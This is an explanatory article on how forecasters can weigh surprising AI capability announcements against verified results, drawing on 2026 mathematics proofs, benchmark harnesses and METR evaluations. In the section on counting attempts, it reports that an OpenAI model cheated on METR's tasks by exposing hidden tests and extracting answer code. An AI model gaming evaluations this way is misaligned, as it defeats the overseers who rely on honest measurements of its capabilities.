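# Surprising AI capability announcements and what they imply for forecasts of AI progress

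## What is a surprising capability announcement, and what can it be evidence of?

AI developers regularly announce that their systems can do something new, and forecasters then have to decide whether to change their estimates of how fast the field is moving. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which reported that an unreleased model had settled a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for a solution to each. OpenAI's answer was that the flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Roughly 10,000 copies of the model, working at once and exchanging messages,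 reached the proof about 88 hours after the company started the first copies.

OpenAI wrote that it wanted to inform the world "about the pace of AI progress", and that its result about fluids was further evidence of a new period of that progress. A forecaster therefore has to assess a claim about AI progress as well as a theorem, and it takes several steps to get from the theorem to the claim about progress.

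### Surprise against a recorded forecast

Reactions on the day are a poor guide to whether the announcement was surprising. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof, if correct, by far the most important yet produced by an AI model. Yet the mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that everyone had agreed this would be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Both remarks can be true, but both came after the event, when people can easily misremember what they had expected.

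For forecasting purposes, a surprise is an outcome to which a forecast recorded beforehand gave a low probability. The standard measure of its size is −log₂(p) bits, where p is that probability. An outcome given 50% carries 1 bit, the same as a coin landing heads. An outcome given 5% carries about 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row. Halving the probability adds one bit, and an outcome forecast as certain carries none.

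Several groups recorded forecasts that bear on the OpenAI proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Problem by various dates. Dan Mayland, a professional "superforecaster" (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record), answered the same question in the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

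Users of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' predictions, had answered some related questions. The broadest, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, also counts human solvers. The user isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next one. The strictest, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires that the AI work on its own and that the result appear in a peer-reviewed publication.

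| Forecast | Outcome | Probability | Surprise if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median), Aug–Sep 2025 | AI solves or substantially assists, by 2027 | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| LEAP experts (median), Aug–Sep 2025 | The same, by 2030 | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| Mayland, Forecasting Research Institute | The same, by 2027 | 2% | 5.6 bits |
| Mayland, Forecasting Research Institute | The same, by 2030 | 40% | 1.3 bits |
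| Metaculus, Jan 2025 | Anyone solves another problem before 2028 | 58% | 0.8 bits |
| isinlor's question, Nov 2025 | AI solves the next problem | 38% | 1.4 bits |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI alone, peer-reviewed, before 2030 | 26.5% | 1.9 bits |

The figures range from under 1 bit to nearly 6, and much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. Mayland's 2% was based almost entirely on the Clay Institute's rules rather than on AI. The rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and its acceptance, so a solution had to appear before the end of 2025 to count by 2027. Under the same rule, OpenAI's proof cannot count before September 2028. The event to which experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 has therefore not happened, and this proof cannot make it happen in time. If the Institute accepts the proof before the end of 2030, the fair figure is the experts' 20%,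 or 2.3 bits, which is a mild surprise. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving 50% or more and another quarter giving 10% or less.

Narrow descriptions also inflate surprise, and almost any event looks astonishing if it is described in enough detail afterwards. As of October 2025, only twelve users had answered Metaculus (2021), which asks when someone will prove the Navier–Stokes smoothness conjecture false, and their median answer was 2081. A larger group of 61 expected the next Millennium Problem of any kind to be solved in July 2030. The forecaster should therefore pick the question before looking at the answer, or at least pick the one that people were actually asking.

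The measure in bits doesn't show whether a surprise was above or below the forecast. A surprise above the forecast means more capability than expected, or the same capability sooner; a surprise below it means less, or later. The Millennium Problems provide examples of both. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of them, within "a year or year and a half", as LEAP's forecasters noted. Eighteen months later, six of the seven problems were still open, by Quanta Magazine's count in September 2026. OpenAI's proof came a little after Hassabis's date, and from a different company, but it was earlier than the LEAP medians. Companies don't usually announce that a predicted date has passed, so a forecaster who learns about AI mainly from announcements will see the surprises above the forecast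 and miss many of those below it.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Even a true and surprising announcement can mean different things for the pace of progress, depending on whether it is evidence about the level (how capable AI is now), the rate (how fast the level is rising) or the acceleration (whether the rate is rising).

Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100, 110, 120 and 130 in years 1 to 4. The level in year 4 is 130, the rate is 10 points a year, and the acceleration is zero. If the index had gone 100, 110, 122, 136 instead, the rate would have risen from 10 to 12 to 14, and progress would have been accelerating. Now suppose that, in the first case, everyone expects 140 in year 5 and a developer announces a model that scores 147. There are at least four ways to interpret the extra seven points.

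| Reading of the 147 | Level in year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Years from year 5 until the index reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is wrong; the true level is 140 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 6.0 |
| A one-off jump, then the old rate | 147 | 157 | 167 | 5.3 |
| A new steady rate of 17 a year | 147 | 164 | 181 | 3.1 |
| A rate that grows by 7 every year | 147 | 171 | 202 | 1.9 |

If the score is right, the announcement establishes the level but not the rate, because the last three rows are identical in year 5 and first differ in year 6. They are just seven points apart that year, so if the index is noisy, it may take several more years to distinguish them. The announcement can still shift a forecaster's credence (the probability a person gives to a claim) between the rows, but only to the extent that some rows made a score of 147 more likely in advance than others did.

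The last column is a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach some level. Real timelines are usually spread over many dates. For example, the LEAP answers are 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which puts the median somewhere in the 2030s.

Forecast dates are sensitive to the rate of progress because the time left is the remaining distance divided by that rate. A 60-point gap takes six years to close at 10 points a year and five years at 12. With a 120-point gap, the same two extra points a year bring the date forward by two years. In the table, a jump in level alone moves the date by about eight months, but reading the same jump as acceleration moves it by four years.

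Forecasts that assume doubling are just as sensitive. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland also predicted the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. He assumed the share would roughly double each year and got 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. One flat year in between would cut the 2030 figure by about half, and he said a flat year would change his forecast "in dramatic ways".

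### Benchmarks, the ECI and the time horizon

AI capability can't be measured directly, so researchers usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard can only distinguish between systems near that level of ability. Spreading out the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so close to the ceiling that further improvement no longer registers. According to *Interpreting ECI*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, this typically takes one to three years.

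The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around this. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number per model. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits an S-shaped curve of roughly this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s is how steeply the score rises as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can put easy old tests and hard new ones on one scale. The scale's zero and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at medium effort) at 150, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps its own version, the AECI. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal, and according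 to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

An index of this kind is better for ranking models than for measuring the distance between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the intervals between scores. The step from 130 to 150 therefore need not be the same gain in capability as the step from 150 to 170. This is a serious problem for claims about acceleration, which compare the sizes of successive steps, but a fairly small one for claims about the level of capability.

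The time horizon has more natural units. It is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, maintains the best-known version. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP's panellists forecast it in 2026 alongside the arrival of general AI. Time horizons tend to grow by doubling, so the word "acceleration" is ambiguous. A horizon that reaches 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours at equal intervals is accelerating in hours but growing steadily in doublings. Forecasters generally count doublings, so by acceleration they mean that the doubling time is getting shorter.

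OpenAI's proof resembles a benchmark with a single, extremely hard question, and isn't a score on either scale. The company used some 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) on that question. We can therefore learn from the proof how good AI is at mathematics at very large expense, but rather little about how it became that good.

### When a surprise is evidence

Bayes' rule gives the link between an observation and the hypotheses that might explain it. In its odds form it reads:

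odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose you think the odds that a neighbour is away are 1 to 4, a credence of 20%. Then you see that her letterbox is overflowing. If that happens on 60% of the days when she is away and 10% of the days when she is at home, the likelihood ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 4, and your credence rises to 60%. If she is careless about her post and the box overflows on 50% of the days when she is at home, the ratio is only 1.2 and your credence rises to 23%.

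The same arithmetic applies to the pace of AI. A forecaster might give 25% to "progress has sped up" and 75% to "progress is steady". If an announcement like OpenAI's had a 20% chance under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the forecaster's 25% rises to 40%. If it had a 10% chance under both, the 25% doesn't change. The forecaster is about equally surprised in both cases (3 bits in the first, 3.3 in the second) but learns about the pace only in the first. Measured in bits, the evidence is the difference between how surprising the event is under each hypothesis, which in the first case is 3.3 minus 2.3, or 1 bit. These percentages are made up, and most of the disagreement is about which percentages are defensible.

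Some facts make the Navier–Stokes proof more probable under steady progress. Mathematicians told NPR that human researchers had been closing in on a solution. OpenAI also set its agents to work on every open Millennium Problem and several others, so the event to explain is that they solved at least one famous problem, which is more likely than their solving this one in particular. But OpenAI also reported a "step change" in the performance of a model it had been training only since 28 August, which would favour the hypothesis of faster progress if outsiders could confirm it.

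A forecaster therefore has to ask three questions about any announcement. The first is whether it is true. The announcement of this proof probably is, although Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a mismatch between the written proof and the computer-checked version. The second is whether a forecast of the same event, written down beforehand, gave it a low probability. The third is which hypothesis about the rate of progress made it more probable, and by how much.

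## How can an announced capability be told from a verified one?

When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had seen o3 solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. He said every other model scored below 2%. Four months later Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Both figures seem to be genuine, since Chen was describing o3 running with a great deal of computing power and Epoch AI tested a different version under different conditions.

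An announced capability is something a developer says its system can do, before anyone independent has checked it. A verified capability is one that people or tools outside the developer's control have confirmed, under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the claim, and six checks bring most of them out:

1. Who ran the test?
2. Had the developer or the model already seen the tasks or the answers?
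3. Which software surrounded the model, and how much computing did it use?
4. How many attempts did the testers make, and which did they report?
5. How much did humans help?
6. Can outsiders repeat the result?

### Who ran the test

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Both models solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's outside the official process, so only DeepMind's gold was verified when it was announced. The difference mattered fairly little in practice, because OpenAI published its proofs and any competent mathematician could read them. It would have mattered much more for a claim with no published work to inspect.

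An outside tester also establishes which model a claim is about. According to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), Meta admitted in April 2025 that it had promoted benchmark scores from a different version of a model than the one it gave developers. Anyone who tested the developers' version could have noticed the difference.

An outside evaluation may be only partly independent. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the write-up before publication (METR, 2026). METR understood this review to be a check for confidential material and says it did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

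Independent testers make mistakes too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether AI models can hack, and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* said the model broke in on the first try. However, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They started inside the network, without login credentials. AISI therefore verified that the model can take over such a network from within, but not that it can get in from outside.

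### Whether the tasks were hidden

A high benchmark score may reflect memory if the developer has the questions and answers. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still preparing when it published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on them.

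There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But Epoch AI couldn't have detected a breach by rerunning the same problems, because a model that had memorised the answers would do well in both tests. A tester would have to compare the model's scores on problems the developer holds with its scores on equally hard problems the developer has never seen. This still matters because OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the 338 problems now in FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the 43 hardest, and to interpret that score, a reader first needs to know how many of those problems the company already had.

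The answer to an unsolved problem can't be leaked, but a problem listed as unsolved may already have a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder.

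Even people who know that a problem marked "open" may already have been solved can miss an existing solution. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and a friend believed to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports this case and gives a rough base rate for the mistake. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to go through 700 problems marked "open". The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two-thirds of the 13 solutions were already in print.

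Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and GPT-5 was able to do it. But this is a different capability from the one Weil announced, and it is much weaker evidence of the ability to do new mathematics.

### Which harness, and how much computing

A model is always tested with software around it, called the harness or scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and chances to retry. The choice of harness can greatly change the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

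The lower score, 62.7%, comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Under this harness, a model carries forward from one move to the next only what it writes in its notes. The higher score, 99.9%, comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record of a game when it gets too long. The higher score did not come from more computing, since that run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring run cost $26,000. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under the adapter.

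ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models with each other and the adapter to find out how well a model can do with its maker's own tools. Roughly, the adapter score is the better guide to the current level of capability, and a series of Standard scores is the better guide to the rate of progress. The comparison that spread in September 2026 was misleading because it set Astra's adapter score of 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW had published the same comparison.

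| Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 |
| Reasoning kept and record condensed, for both | 38.3% | 99.9% | 62 |
| Mixed, as widely reported | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 |

The middle row is only a rough comparison, because OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% itself, on the public games, which seem to be somewhat easier. The headline comparison was wrong, but the gain is very large in every row, which still supports the claim that Astra was a big step up from Sol. ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" but says it does not claim Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence).

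The 38.3% score corrects an earlier one that understated Sol's ability. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why Sol had done so badly at these games and published its explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had a motive to look for settings that raised its score, but its explanation is specific enough for others to test, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with it.

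OpenAI's test of o3 differed from Epoch AI's in several ways at once. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power while the model worked on each problem, or a different set of problems (180 from November 2024, against 290 in Epoch AI's test). Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that OpenAI also said the released o3 was "tuned for speed".

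If the 290 problems include all of the original 180, the change of problem set can't account for the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45, so if the released o3 had solved those same 45 problems and none of the new ones, it would have scored 15.5%. It scored about 10%, or some 29 problems, so some of the gap must come from the scaffold, the computing power or the model. OpenAI's own results from December 2024 included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, and a reader who had looked beyond the number in the livestream would have been much less surprised in April.

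A similar gap had appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported a score of over 32% on FrontierMath when the model could use a Python tool, but the model scored 11% in Epoch AI's test, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI gave much the same possible reasons for the gap and wrote that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

### How many attempts, and which ones count

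Suppose a model has a 2.5% chance of solving each problem in a large set of open problems. If it tries 40 of them independently, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.025)^40, or about 64%. If the company reports only the success, readers cannot tell whether the model usually solves such problems or rarely does.

In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. This is good reporting because it includes the 344 failures, which lets readers estimate the cost of each solution. If the stated cost is for each problem attempted, each solution cost about forty times as much, or around $10,000. AISI was similarly careful in reporting its Zero Energy results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (an infrastructure fault cut off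 the twelfth), and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

Counting attempts is harder when the model cheats. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task Sol packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had three ways to score these attempts:

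| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Changing the scoring rule moves Sol's result from 11.3 to 270 hours, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the pace on METR's original chart, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

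The usual scoring rule counts an attempt that breaks the task's rules as a failure, because it isn't evidence that the model could have done the task honestly. But the model might have been able to do so and taken the shortcut anyway, in which case this scoring understates its ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

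### How much humans helped

Barreto and his friend Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Price would then give the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until he had something that looked workable. By early January 2026 they had a solution to another Erdős problem, number 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The model produced the proof, but the two people chose the problem, wrote the misleading prompt and decided when to stop, so neither "AI solved it" nor "humans used a tool" is quite right.

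It helps to separate what people did before the model produced its answer from what they did afterwards. Choosing promising problems, supplying hints and rejecting bad drafts all make success more likely, so a claim about what the model can do alone should exclude or at least list them. Checking a finished proof and rewriting it more clearly don't count against the model, although they may be most of the work for a user. Price says he can't verify the solutions he gets, and he depends on Barreto to find mathematicians who will.

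OpenAI's unit distance result, announced in May 2026, held up. In 1946, Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed it, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. OpenAI published the counterexample with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed and simplified the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Within weeks, other mathematicians had used related techniques on a different Erdős conjecture.

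The theorem is therefore verified, but the account of how the model reached it is not, because outsiders could not use the model and the original paper named only "OpenAI" as its author. The mathematicians could vouch for the proof but could not rule out hints or failed attempts along the way. A forecaster can be nearly certain that the theorem is true and still treat that account as announced but unverified.

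### Whether outsiders can repeat it

A mathematical proof is unusually easy to recheck, especially if it is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. But rechecking most claims about AI requires the model, the tasks, the code and the raw results.

METR publishes its time-horizon code and data, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes, and outsiders use them. METR's original analysis treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.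 This is one pseudonymous forum post, with code written mostly by AI, so it shouldn't carry much weight alone, but anyone can download the code to check it. The post also says that METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time but couldn't be tested without more data.

Repeating a test also repeats its faults, so outsiders need to be able to examine the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 hand-checked software problems as a more reliable version of an existing benchmark. OpenAI later audited the 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each. Of these problems, 59.4% had serious faults, and in 35.5% the tests checked for details that the problem did not require, so they failed correct solutions.

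The audit found 82 faulty problems among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. A model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%, and observers might conclude that progress had stalled when the model had only run out of solvable problems. The audit also found contamination, which inflates scores because models have already seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

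OpenAI had advised everyone to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited that benchmark and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both audits are to the company's credit, and they show that a benchmark's popularity or a developer's recommendation is weak evidence of its quality.

Sometimes a developer publishes a conclusion with too little evidence for outsiders to verify it. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. In its May review, METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected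 the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and evidence from the months since the model's release supported it.

Anthropic was claiming that a capability was absent, which reverses the usual incentive, because a developer that wants to release a model gains from showing that it can't do something dangerous. The same six checks apply. Evidence shown to an outside reviewer may also not be available to everyone else. When METR reported on Anthropic's pace of progress in November 2026, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

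### A worked discount for announcements

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to turn these checks into a rough discount on an announced capability. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular capability. The developer would announce it with probability 0.9 if the model had it and 0.1 if it didn't. An independent test would come out positive with probability 0.95 if the model had it and 0.05 if it didn't.

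Of 1,000 hypothetical capability claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. Developers announce 90 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones. Half of the announced claims are therefore true, so an announcement should raise a forecaster's credence in a claim from 10% to 50%. Outsiders then test all 180 announced claims. About 86 of the true ones pass, as do four or five of the false ones, so 95% of the claims that pass are true. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds that a claim is true from 1:9 to 1:1, and passing the test has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises them to 19:1.

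Even when developers are fairly honest, half of their announcements can be false. This happens if they have only 10% of the capabilities they might announce, and they announce 90% of those they have and 10% of those they lack. People often confuse the share of missing capabilities that are announced with the share of announcements that are false. The latter depends heavily on the prior, which is the initial 10% in this example. That prior should come from the existing trend and from verified results for similar models. A claim slightly above the last verified score deserves a prior far above 10%. A claim that a model solves 25% of problems when every other model solves under 2% may deserve a prior below 10%.

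The chance that a developer announces a real capability matters less than one might think. Companies sometimes keep a capability quiet for commercial or security reasons, but lowering the 0.9 to 0.6 only takes the 50% down to 40%. The chance of a false announcement matters much more:

| Chance of announcing a capability that isn't real | Credence after the announcement | Credence after a passed test |
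|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 83% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 79% |

How much to discount an announced capability depends on what the developer gains from a false claim, how soon others would catch it, and how the developer's earlier claims turned out. The discount can differ a lot within one company, as two OpenAI announcements show. The unit distance result deserved a much smaller discount than Weil's post about the Erdős problems, because nine prominent mathematicians had read the paper before publication, while the post took little effort to write.

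Track records should also be specific to the kind of claim. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's scores for o3 and o3-mini were both less than half of OpenAI's, so in mid-2025 forecasters could sensibly have expected an outside test to give less than half of the next score OpenAI reported on that benchmark. Applying the same discount to Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been a mistake, because ARC Prize measured that score itself.

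The quality of the test matters just as much, and it determines what a failure means. Starting from the 50% after the announcement:

| Test | Passes if real | Passes if not real | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |
| Poor harness, or tests that reject correct answers | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% |
| Leaked tasks, or undetected cheating | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |

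When a model is tested with a poor harness, a pass is still convincing but a failure isn't, so Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 should not have been treated as convincing evidence of what it couldn't do. If the tasks have leaked, only a failure is convincing. AISI makes a related point about Zero Energy, saying that its results show only the minimum its models can do.

The calculation can go wrong in two ways that the tables don't show. First, the claim can change partway through. Epoch AI's 10% result was strong evidence against "the o3 that people can use solves 25% of FrontierMath", but almost none against "some version of o3 did so with a great deal of computing". Second, the outside test may be unable to catch errors that the developer's own test missed. If a developer announces a score on leaked problems and an outsider reruns the same problems, a false claim will nearly always pass again,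 so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the forecaster should stay near 50%.

Some capabilities have no good test yet. In November 2026 METR extended its suite with longer and more open-ended tasks, in a report whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America (2026), *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Software can score a coding task thousands of times, while a task like this one needs an expert's opinion on every answer, and experts disagree. Forecasters will therefore have to discount an announcement that a model has good research judgement for longer than an announcement about code or proofs.

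## How have the AI mathematics claims of 2026 held up?

The theorems have held up better than the descriptions that came with them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have found a fatal error in any of the year's headline results, and independent checkers have certified the most famous one, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the problems have been mismatches between the announcements and the mathematics. One paper did not match its own code, and dozens of code files left out the main theorem of the paper they accompanied.

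The year's earlier claims were smaller. In January OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic said their systems had together solved an Erdős problem, though some mathematicians found the solution close to earlier human work, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The unit distance result followed in May. Over the summer came OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about groups. The largest claims then arrived within eleven weeks:

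| Date | Claim | Material released | Outside checks | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Sep | OpenAI: a fluid pushed by an outside force can break down (Navier–Stokes) | Paper and Lean code | A Cambridge-led team compared the two | Why paper and code differ; Clay's review |
| 6 Oct | OpenAI: 722 manuscripts | Papers, about 290 with Lean code | Piecemeal; three retractions | Systematic checks |
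| 26 Oct | OpenAI: Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | The model's proof | No verdict reported | An expert verdict |
| 26 Oct | OpenAI: Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Paper; Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound | Two researchers posted simpler proofs | Verdict of an expert review |
| 26 Oct | Anthropic: Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Its own paper and Lean version | Part of the same review | Verdict of the review |
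| 26 Oct | OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory exists | Lean code, then the written proof on 25 Nov | Five physicists | The mass gap; whether the result meets Clay's definition |
| 20 Nov | Levent Alpöge with Claude: Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note | Lean and Mathlib communities; Andrew Sutherland | A readable proof; Clay's review |
| 20 Nov | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge: a fluid can break down with no outside force | 79-page paper, without a data file it needs | None reported | The data file; a first outside check |

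### What a Lean check establishes

To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or a model writes the statement and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel can have bugs, but that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

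Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The Lean version is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it.

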